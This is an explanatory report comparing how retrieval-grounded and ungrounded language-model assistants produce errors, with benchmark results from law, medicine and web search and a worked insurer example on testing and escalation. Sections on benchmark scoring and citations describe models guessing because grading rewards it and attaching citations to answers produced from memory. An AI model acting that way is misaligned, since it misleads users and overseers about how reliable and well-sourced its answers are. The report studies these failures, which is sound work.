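# How retrieval-grounded and ungrounded language model assistants fail, and when to escalate to human review

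## How grounded and ungrounded assistants produce an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue writing one small fragment at a time. Companies and public bodies use such models to build assistants that answer questions from customers and staff. An *ungrounded assistant* answers from what the model learned in training, with no documents supplied for the question. A *grounded assistant* receives passages from documents along with each question and is instructed to answer from them. Grounding is usually done by *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

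Organisations care about the difference between grounded and ungrounded answers because they are responsible for what their assistants tell people. For example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a customer about a bereavement-fare rule that did not exist (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*).

From here on, this report uses an invented insurer as its example. The insurer's assistant receives 10,000 questions a week. It answers from an *approved knowledge base*, the set of documents that the insurer has checked and allows it to use. The knowledge base covers 9,200 of these questions but not the other 800.

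One of the 9,200 comes from a customer who has just returned from six weeks abroad. A pipe burst on her last day away, and she asks whether her home policy covers the damage. The insurer's current policy wording covers water damage if the home has been empty for no more than 45 days in a row. Six weeks is 42 days, so she is covered.

### The ungrounded assistant

The model takes in the question as a string of tokens (words or parts of words). It uses its weights, which are billions of fixed numbers, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats until the answer is complete. Neither the model nor the software opens a policy document during this process. What the model can state from its weights alone is called its *parametric memory*.

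*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's "memory" as knowledge it reconstructs while answering, rather than entries it looks up as a database would. Brink and colleagues explain that recall comes from patterns spread over many weights, so no single weight holds a fact. The model therefore has no entry for "days a home may stand empty" and no field naming a source. Suppose the training text contained hundreds of home policies from other insurers, most with a 30-day limit. The most likely continuation is then "30 days", and the model wrongly tells the customer that she is not covered, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the correct one would have.

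Ye and colleagues could test how far this kind of recall depends on what a model has seen, because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. On multiple-choice questions, the largest model chose correctly more than 80% of the time for facts in that text and about 44% of the time for events after its training ended. The second figure somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because they had first removed every question that any of their models could answer in open form. Their other result probably matters more to users. When they asked the same model to judge its own answers, it judged about four in five correctly on familiar material and little more than half on unfamiliar material. Asking a model whether it is sure is therefore least useful on unfamiliar material, where users most need the check. An insurer's terms will often be unfamiliar to the model, because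 the insurer changed them recently or never published them.

*NanoKnow* (2026) describes finding where in the training data a model learned a given fact as an open research question. Brink and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of three models with seven or eight billion weights, and these classifiers detected with high accuracy whether a model had drawn on its memory or on text in its prompt. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which a customer using a chat window does not have, and it does not identify the particular text behind a remembered answer. Asking the assistant for a reference does not help, because the reference is generated text too. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that models without retrieval commonly produce broken links and made-up titles and authors.

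### The grounded assistant

Grounding begins before a customer asks anything, when people at the insurer decide which documents the assistant may use. They choose the policy wording in force, withdraw the version it replaced, and label each file with the product, region and dates it applies to. This is the only step at which a person vouches for the content, and later steps use the documents without checking them. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide warns that search results may still include a file for a short period after it is removed.

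Software then splits the documents into passages, because a whole policy booklet is too large to search well. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens, roughly 600 English words, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring passages. Splitting at fixed lengths is quick and predictable, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it cuts through the middle of an argument. In an insurance document, the cut may fall between a rule and its exception. The software also converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

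When the question arrives, the system may first rewrite it as a search query, such as "water damage unoccupied home limit". It can then use keyword search, which scores shared words, or semantic search, which compares embeddings and so can find passages that express the same idea in different words. In OpenAI's example, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on keyword similarity and 65% on semantic similarity, while a sentence about a delicious moon cake scores higher on keyword similarity. Keyword search is safer for policy numbers, proper names and other rare strings, according to Tang and colleagues. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings, and a second model often reorders the results. OpenAI's file search tool does all of this by default and passes on at most 20 passages.

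None of these scores measures whether a passage is true or still in force. They can also favour a document because of its language or style. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows a question through an Indian insurer's assistant that works in English, Hindi and Telugu. The assistant's ranking favours text that is recent, well written and in a well-resourced language, so a circular in Telugu ranks below one in English.

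The system then combines the instructions, the chosen passages, and the customer's question into a prompt. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares adding retrieved passages to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. More passages do not always help, because models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input.

The model then generates the answer token by token, using the same calculation as before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this step "an information-creation event", which is more accurate than describing it as reading out a document. The passage with the 45-day limit makes "45" a far more probable continuation, but the weights that make "30" more likely still contribute to the calculation. Brink and colleagues observe that errors in these systems often arise when the model does not use what the search found.

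The last step is citation. In the system that Anthropic's *Citations* guide describes, software splits the supplied documents into sentences, and the answer comes back in pieces, each of which can link to a page or a range of characters. Anthropic has guaranteed that these links point to real places in the supplied documents, which rules out made-up references, but the linked passage may still not support the claim. The guide also warns that when a developer asks for particular values from a document, some may come back without a citation.

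Newer systems follow a less fixed order of steps. Tang and colleagues describe *agentic* retrieval, in which the model itself chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. It can search again if the first query was badly worded, which a system with a single fixed pass cannot do. The model may also have several places to look. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) presents an assistant for insurance agents at the American company Safety Insurance, with separate tools for finding a policy, opening its details and searching the documentation. However, a model that is free to skip the search can answer from memory, even in a product sold as grounded.

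### Correct answers and supported answers

An answer is *correct* if it matches the facts, here the terms of the customer's contract. It is *supported* if the supplied passages contain what it claims. Either property can hold without the other, and the burst pipe gives an example of each combination:

| | The supplied passages support the answer | The supplied passages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
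| **Correct** | "You are covered; the limit is 45 days." The search found the clause in the current wording. | The same answer, but the search found only a guide to claim forms. The model reproduced the limit from a copy of the wording in its training data. |
| **Incorrect** | "You are not covered; the limit is 30 days." The search found an old wording that nobody had withdrawn. | "You are not covered; burst pipes need a separate add-on." No such add-on exists, and no document mentions one. |

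Computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" when it sticks to the documents the model received. Magesh and colleagues, who tested research tools for lawyers, use the word only when the answer is based on the law that governs the question. In this report, "supported" means "grounded" in the computer scientists' sense, so an *unsupported claim* is one that the supplied documents do not back, whether or not it is true.

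Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) argue in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* that an unsupported answer is a problem even when it is true. They asked commercial grounded assistants 18 general-knowledge questions, three times each, after confirming that the documents did not contain the answers. A product running on Google's Gemini answered 53 of the 54 times, and 33 of those answers were right. The three work for CustomGPT.ai, a competitor in the same test, so a reader may want to discount the comparison between products. Their affiliation doesn't undermine the point that a grounded assistant can answer from the model's memory when the documents lack the answer. Memory did well here because the questions concerned public facts, but the model would have much less to draw on if the questions were about one insurer's private terms.

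The opposite case, in which the assistant faithfully repeats a wrong document, is harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues show an answer from the legal tool Lexis+ AI that applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the US Supreme Court had already overruled. The answer cited a real case that described the old test and had not itself been overruled. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because the link works and the cited text matches the answer. A check that compares the answer with its passages will not detect the error. The insurer has to catch the 30-day wording at the approval step or rely on somebody noticing it later.

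In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2026), 154 people questioned a grounded assistant about car insurance contracts in Quebec, and both kinds of wrong answer appeared. One participant reported that the assistant had invented an exclusion in the standard form. Another said that it had drawn on a different, very rare contract, which looks more like faithful use of the wrong document. Satisfaction scores are a poor guide to either kind of error, since participants rated fewer than 3% of the 3,759 answers negatively and the more knowledgeable ones spotted the serious errors.

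A correct statement can carry a *misgrounded citation*, a reference to a real source that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly affirms the constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A cited source can also support an answer that the model produced without using it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from memory, then attach a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*, and in their experiment it affected up to 57% of citations. It would make no difference today to the customer with the burst pipe. But if the insurer had cut its limit to 40 days and the assistant kept producing 45, it would tell her that she was covered when she was not.

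### When the documents do not cover the question

Among the week's 800 uncovered questions is one from a man whose electric scooter caught fire while charging in the shared hallway of his building. He asks whether his policy pays for the hallway. No approved document deals with batteries or with shared areas. The assistant can respond in five ways:

- It can invent a rule, for example that clause 14 covers battery fires up to a fixed sum, when the policy has no clause 14. A specific false statement with no source behind it is a *fabrication*.
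- It can answer from parametric memory with what home policies generally do, which may or may not hold for this insurer.
- It can ask the man for clarification.
- It can decline, for example by telling him that the documents do not cover the point. This is *abstention*.
- It can pass the question to a person who decides what he is told, which is *escalation*.

The same calculation produces the first two, and only someone who already knows the right answer can tell them apart.

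Clarification helps when the user can supply the missing information. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) uses this as the test for whether an assistant should ask a question or abstain. His example is a worker who asks whether he is entitled to redundancy pay. The assistant finds the right clause and replies that employees are entitled to it after two years of service, without establishing that this worker has served only fourteen months. The answer is faithful to a correct document but still misleads him, and asking how long he had worked there would have prevented that. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) adds that the user must be able to settle the matter without already knowing the answer. The scooter question fails Baidya's test because nothing the scooter's owner could add would put a rule about hallways into the documents. Assistants seem to ask too rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026)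 reports that models rarely ask about an ambiguous question even when they can recognise the ambiguity.

Abstention and escalation often occur together, but they are separate acts. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, the assistant first states that it is abstaining and gives a type of reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. The system then escalates to a suitable person. An insurer could have its assistant abstain without escalating. The man who asked would then get an honest reply but no answer, and no employee would spend time on his question.

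An assistant may also escalate when its documents have no gaps. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for a company assistant that chooses an action before it writes anything. The assistant refuses a request that the policy prohibits and that nobody could approve. It escalates if only an authorised person can give permission or if the policy requires human review, even when the text is clear. After those checks, it considers asking the customer for a missing fact, and answering from the policy comes last. Other designs escalate less readily. Under the instructions in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a bank assistant transfers a customer only when it is sure that nothing else is possible or, unless the bank's documents provide otherwise, once the customer has asked for a person four times.

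A more basic difficulty for the insurer's assistant is that nothing distinguishes its 800 questions from the other 9,200 when they arrive. A search normally returns the nearest passages it has, however poorly they match, so it doesn't produce the empty result that would identify these questions. The default minimum score in OpenAI's file search tool, for example, is zero. The search for the scooter question returns passages on fire damage, liability to neighbours and perhaps bicycles. All of them are approved and roughly on topic, and the model has to write its reply with them in its prompt.

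## Comparing the errors of grounded and ungrounded assistants

An ungrounded assistant will probably give the scooter's owner a definite answer about the fire in the hallway. Researchers measure how much documents help by asking the same model the same questions with and without them and counting the errors. Models usually make fewer errors with documents, but the difference depends heavily on the questions, the model and the definition of an error.

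### Why an ungrounded model invents answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors to how models learn from text and how developers grade them.

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout its training text. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen Kalai's birthday can't infer it from other people's and can only spread its probability across the days of the year. The insurer's 45-day limit is a slightly worse case, because most insurers in the example chose 30 days, and that pattern leads to the wrong answer.

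Kalai and colleagues put a number on this by comparing two tasks: writing an answer, and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of invalid answers) − δ

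The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies, and ordinary training on text tends to keep it small. The middle term is also tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model has never seen the birthday, it sorts no better than chance, so its error rate is 50% in sorting and close to 100% in writing.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts are in this position. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be one the sample missed. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has had only that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theory seems to hold in practice. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more often the rarer a concept was in their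 training data. In its own tests, models responded to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones.

Not every assistant has to invent things. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never do so if it had a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound applies to models that have been trained on text but not yet trained further to be helpful and accurate. That further training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure.

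"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models often guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of how developers score them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore expects 0.3 points from guessing and zero from abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

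Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 70% sure of "30 days" would then expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points from answering and would do better to abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.7.

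The account of grading rests on an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, and an experiment that trained similar models under both scoring rules would make it more convincing. It does fit the behaviour of grounded assistants, and Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models that search. A model can copy an arbitrary fact from a retrieved passage, but if the search misses the passage, the model still has the habits that its training rewarded.

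### Error rates with and without web search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 950 deliberately difficult questions about law, medical guidelines, research and programming. A second model wrote follow-up questions so that errors could build up over a conversation. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. Except in programming, where citations are rare, an automated judge fetched the full text of each source and checked whether the reference was right and whether the source contained the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

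Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best, hallucinating in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2% of cases, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

These rates sound worse than they are. Outside programming, they are calculated per claim, and one long answer may contain dozens of claims. A model without search also has to cite from memory, so a true statement with a wrong reference counts as an error. The benchmark's designers also sought niche subjects, because models had already neared perfect scores on easier tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On LongFact, which covers well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had an error rate of around 1% even without search.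 An insurer's questions are probably closer to the niche subjects.

The errors that remained with search were often misgrounded citations. In one example, a model cited the real paper behind SimpleQA and claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The link works and the title fits, so a reader has to open the paper to notice the error. The automated judge is also weakest at assessing content. It agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but on 88% of decisions about content, while the two humans agreed with each other on about 93% of the content decisions.

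Fan and colleagues tested the leading models at the start of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so current error rates may well be lower. Developers' own reports do not necessarily provide those rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, evaluates hallucinations using cases that users had flagged. These cases are useful for checking known problems, but they cannot show the error rate on ordinary questions or how search affects it.

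### Legal research tools and the promise of no hallucinations

The open web is a poor stand-in for an approved knowledge base, and sellers of professional tools have argued that a closed collection of trusted documents solves the problem. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in law with over 200 queries that they wrote themselves. They registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand. They compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) with the general-purpose model GPT-4.

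The retrieval tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and GPT-4 did so more often. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The products date from 2024 and GPT-4 is several generations old, so these percentages are a poor basis for choosing a legal tool today, but the breakdown of the errors stays relevant for longer.

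Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI or Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, meaning refusals or answers without proper citations, to more than 60% of the queries. A tool that seldom gives complete answers can have a low hallucination rate per query and still be unreliable when it does answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave fewer than 40 complete answers per 100 queries, and at least 17 of them contained a hallucination, which is more than four in ten.

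The vendors had promised much more than this. Casetext, a legal technology company, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

LexisNexis can partly defend its promise because it covers *linked citations*, and a misgrounded citation does not break it as long as the link opens a real case. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be using the word "hallucination" in a different sense from researchers. Casetext's claim is too broad for that defence, but the study did not test its product, CoCounsel. It did test Westlaw's tool, which produced a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, a fabrication under any definition. A buyer who hears "hallucination-free" should ask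 whether the promise covers the existence of the source, its support for the claim, or the truth of the answer. None of the vendors had published evidence for its claims when Magesh and colleagues wrote.

### Two medical tests of the same model with and without documents

The legal study compared finished products with a different model, so its results cannot separate the effect of the documents from that of everything else the companies built. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, came closer to isolating the effect of documents. They used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to check 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital for problems such as a wrong dose. They ran the model once without documents and once with the package inserts for the prescribed drugs in its prompt. Two senior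 pharmacists marked an assertion as a hallucination if it contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance.

The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and on 10 (4.7%) with them. Of the 42 errors, 19 were wrong advice about doses, 16 were drug interactions that the insert did not mention, and 7 were false statements about what a drug is for. Of the 10 errors that remained with the inserts, 8 were interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model still extrapolates when it is given several overlapping inserts.

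This setting favoured grounding. The software looked up each insert by the drug's code, so it could not retrieve a merely similar passage, as semantic search can. The knowledge base also covered every drug in the sample. By contrast, the insurer's customers type free text, and 8% of their questions have no answer in its documents. The pharmacists checked only the problems the model explicitly stated, not its reasons for passing a prescription, so both error rates are probably underestimates.

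Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, used an ordinary search pipeline of the kind that the insurer might build. It searches a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer and gives the model the best five passages. Five models answered 50 questions with and without it. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a developer with no system in the test, judged the answers against prepared ones. The share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 42% to 4% overall:

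| Model | Hallucination without the guideline | Hallucination with it | Change in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | +0.30 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36 (not significant) |

All five models hallucinated far less with the guideline, but only the three weaker ones became clearly more accurate. A strong model can give the right recommendation from memory and still add an invented detail. That detail counts as a hallucination but only slightly lowers the score on a five-point accuracy scale. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the stronger models also had less room to improve. An organisation that already uses a good model should therefore expect grounding to help more by removing false details than by correcting answers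 that were entirely wrong.

Retrieval also shortened the answers, from an average of 484 words to 264, and longer answers were more likely to contain a hallucination. The improvement remained large after a statistical adjustment for length, so shorter answers alone do not explain it.

The absolute rates deserve more suspicion than the differences. In an earlier round of the same project, three surgeons marked the answers, and the order was almost reversed. They found hallucinations in 7.3% of the answers from a version of ChatGPT that had the guideline and in 1.3% of those from Mistral without it. The automated judge later put Mistral's rate without the guideline at 36%. In the second round, the surgeons' rate across all systems was 16.5%, close to the judge's 18.2%, so the human standard seems to have changed. Vollmer and colleagues treat the later measure as replacing the earlier one. That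 is reasonable, but a figure like "4%" is hard to interpret without knowing who marked the answers and how they defined a hallucination.

The second round also had a problem, because the surgeons could usually tell which answers came from retrieval. The researchers had removed the citations to hide this, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. So their ratings may reflect what they expected of a grounded answer, and their agreement with the judge doesn't prove that the judge is free of the same bias. Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely most on measures computed from the search logs. For example, the search placed the right passage among its top five results for 92% of the questions.

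In both medical studies, the markers judged answers largely against documents that only the grounded version had received. That would be unfair to the ungrounded version in a test of general medical knowledge, but it is the right standard for the insurer, because its own contracts determine which answers are correct.

### An approved list of sources compared with the open web

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) examined whether it is worth restricting which websites an assistant can search. The study put 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology to three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant. Each version answered every question four times with the whole web available and four times with its search limited to two websites, the academy's own and that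 of its journals. Neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setting had produced it.

The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% in the basic version, from 80% to 88% in the middle version and from 81% to 89% in the most advanced. OpenEvidence, which searches only biomedical literature, scored 82%. In the basic version, citing at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or a news site, was associated with half the odds of a better rating. There was no significant association in the most advanced version, perhaps because a better model is less easily misled by a poor source.

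The two stronger versions improved almost entirely because inaccurate answers became correct. Their share of plainly wrong answers barely changed. An approved list might therefore not eliminate an insurer's worst errors, at least if its model is already good.

The test also favored the approved list because the researchers wrote every question from guidelines published on the two approved websites. Real users ask about topics the list doesn't cover, and the open web could do better on those questions. The assistants ran in March 2025 on models that are now well behind the best available. As models get better at judging web pages, the benefit of an approved list will probably shrink, though less for questions about an insurer's private terms.

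### Tests in which retrieval did not help

The best-known study in which retrieval did not help comes from dentistry. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, asked models when dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. GPT-4o scored 78.6% whether or not the relevant American guideline was available through retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with the guideline available.

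Two later publications overstate this result. *Re*, a letter to the journal (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026), describes retrieval as degrading performance in strong models. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a case of retrieval reducing two models' accuracy. Neither drop was statistically significant. The test had 28 true-or-false questions, so a single question was worth 3.6 percentage points. When the prompt began by telling the model that it was an experienced dentist, Gemini scored slightly higher with retrieval than without it. The scores without retrieval came from an earlier study, so the models may have changed in between.

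The scoring rule may matter even more. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues marked refusals and expressions of uncertainty as incorrect, a practice Kalai and colleagues criticise. If the search retrieves the wrong part of the guideline, a grounded assistant should reply that the text does not settle the question, but this rule scores that reply the same as a false answer. The published averages do not show how often this happened.

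A larger study supports a more modest version of the contrary case. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 104 radiology questions. Average accuracy was 67% without retrieval and 69% with one ordinary search of a radiology reference site. Eight models did slightly worse with the search, including GPT-5, which fell from 85 correct answers to 83, and DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 85 to 82. Each drop is too small to mean much by itself, but together they suggest that a single search adds little for a model that already knows the subject.

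Wind and colleagues then tried a system that broke each question into parts and searched separately for evidence on every possible answer. Average accuracy rose to 75%, and GPT-5 reached 92 correct answers out of 104. But a radiologist judged the evidence fully relevant for only 48 of the questions, using a strict standard that allowed no off-topic material. On average, the models answered more than a third of all the questions correctly despite irrelevant evidence, presumably from memory.

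In all of these contrary cases, the answers were public and the models had probably been trained on them. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their result, since large models may already have learned a well-known guideline. They also note that the guideline presents its key information in tables, which software can easily garble when it splits a document into passages. The problem with tables matters to insurers because policy limits often appear in them. The training explanation applies less well to an insurer's private terms.

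### Running the comparison on one's own questions

Published error rates vary so much between settings that an organisation has to measure its own. The insurer could do this with about 300 questions and a few days of staff time.

The insurer should draw the test questions at random from its logs. Questions that staff write while looking at the policy tend to reuse its wording, which makes the search look better than it is. A random sample of 300 would contain about 276 questions that the documents cover and 24 that they do not. The insurer should report the two groups separately, because the assistant should decline or escalate questions in the second group, and a single average would hide a failure to do so. It would be sensible to collect more than 24 of these questions. Fan and colleagues found that errors increased in later turns of a conversation, so some test items should include follow-up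 questions.

Someone who knows the contracts then writes the correct answer to each question before anyone sees the assistant's replies. For a question the documents don't cover, the correct answer is that the information isn't in them.

Both versions need the same model, settings and, as far as possible, instructions. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) gave the two versions different instructions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions from imaginary surgical patients, and its accuracy rose from 68% without documents to 91.3% with retrieval. But the version without documents received only the question, while the version with retrieval also received instructions on safety and on when to defer to a clinician. Such instructions help with emergencies and questions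 unrelated to surgery, which made up a third of the test. On the ordinary clinical questions, retrieval alone did not significantly outperform the model without documents. Prabha and colleagues acknowledge that the missing instructions probably influenced the safety results. The insurer can avoid this problem by telling both versions that they may say "I don't know" and changing only the passages.

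Models can give different answers to the same question, so each version should answer every question several times. In the neurology study, the ratings of Perplexity's basic version varied between attempts on almost a third of the questions. The insurer needs to decide beforehand how to combine the attempts into one result per question. Counting a question as wrong if any attempt was wrong is strict but defensible. Treating four attempts as four separate questions is a mistake, because it makes the sample look four times larger than it is.

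Two people should mark the answers independently, without being told which version produced them. Vollmer's surgeons show that markers will often guess the version anyway, so the marking should rely on specific points that require little judgment. "Does the answer give the limit as 45 days?" is better than "How good is this answer?" Refusals need their own category. If the insurer wants a single score, it can later give each category a weight, along the lines that Kalai and colleagues propose.

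The results then go into a table that pairs the two outcomes for each question. For the hallucinations in Liu and colleagues' 213 prescriptions, it looks like this:

| | Hallucination with inserts | No hallucination with inserts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination without inserts** | 9 | 33 |
| **No hallucination without inserts** | 1 | 170 |

In 179 cases the outcome was the same both ways, and these cases cannot show which version is better. The evidence lies in the other 34. If the inserts made no difference, each of the 34 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and one would expect a split of about 17 to 17. The actual split was 33 to 1. McNemar's test turns this into a single number:

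χ² = (|33 − 1| − 1)² ÷ (33 + 1) = 31² ÷ 34 = 28.26

The 1 subtracted in the brackets is a small correction for using whole-number counts. If the two versions were equally good, a result above 3.84 would turn up less than 5% of the time, so 28.26 is very strong evidence of a difference. Calculated directly from the coin tosses, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 33 to 1 is about 4 in a billion, which supports the same conclusion.

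The improvement is (33 − 1) ÷ 213, or 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 20 points. The insurer should report this range along with the test, because the test doesn't measure the size of the improvement, and with enough questions even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

With few questions, by contrast, a promising difference may be noise. If only five questions change and all five improve, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is 6.3%, just above the usual 5% threshold. For six out of six, it is 3.1%. With numbers this small, the direct calculation is better than the formula. In epilepsy research, Yuan and colleagues added similar solved cases to the prompt and varied the order of the possible answers. Scores rose for six of seven models, but McNemar's test supported the improvement in only one.

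Even if the grounded assistant makes no errors on 300 questions, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For the insurer, that would be up to about 100 wrong answers a week.

The count treats all errors alike. Liu and colleagues did not grade severity either, and they acknowledge this limitation. Giving a customer the wrong office hours and wrongly telling her that a burst pipe is not covered would each add one to the same cell. Someone at the insurer should therefore read every answer that was wrong when the model had the documents. The prescription study had only ten such answers, and the first to read is probably the one the model got right without the inserts but wrong with them.

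## Finding the cause of a wrong grounded answer

Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly tells the customer with the burst pipe that she is not covered because the limit is 30 days. Several faults could cause this. The current policy wording may be missing from the knowledge base, or an old version may still be in it. The search may have missed the right clause, or the model may have received the clause and still written "30". Each fault needs a different repair, so the insurer has to find the cause before changing anything.

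### Five questions to ask in order

Staff can trace most errors by asking five questions in order and stopping at the first "no":

| Question | What a "no" means | What the user sees | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the answer in the knowledge base? | The documents have a gap, or the question assumes something untrue. | A definite answer with a loosely related citation, or none | Add a document or make the assistant decline |
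| 2. Is that document right and current? | An approved document is wrong or out of date. | A clear answer with a working link to text that matches it | Correct, withdraw or relabel the document |
| 3. Did the search find the right passage? | The search or the splitting of documents failed. | A vague answer, a needless refusal or a rule from another product | Change the query, the search method or the passages |
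| 4. Did the model use the passage correctly? | The model misread or overstated it. | An answer close to the source but firmer, broader or more exact | Clarify the source text, tighten the instructions or change the model |
| 5. Does the cited passage support each claim? | The citation is misgrounded. | A link to a real passage that lacks some or all of the claim | Replace the citation or cut the claim |

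To find the cause of a wrong grounded answer, staff need a record of the question, the search query, the passages it returned and the final answer. They should look for the right passage by hand, because the assistant's search may have failed to find it. If they can't tell whether the search or the model was at fault, they can paste the right passage into the prompt and run the question several times. If the answers are then correct, the search was probably at fault. If they are still wrong, the model is probably misreading the passage.

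A wrong answer can have two causes. For example, after an insurer withdraws an old policy wording, it may discover that the search doesn't find the new one. Staff should therefore run the question again after every repair.

### Is the answer in the knowledge base?

The insurer has no page that covers the scooter fire in the shared hallway. It can write one if enough customers ask about batteries, but until then the assistant should decline to answer.

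Other questions have no answer because they assume something untrue. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but many of the systems tested accepted the assumption and answered as if it were true.

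The same could happen if a customer of the insurer asked how to get the refund for going three years without a claim, when no such refund existed. The search would return approved passages about refunds and claim-free discounts, and the model could combine them into a plausible procedure. The customer would have little reason to doubt it, because she already believed the refund existed.

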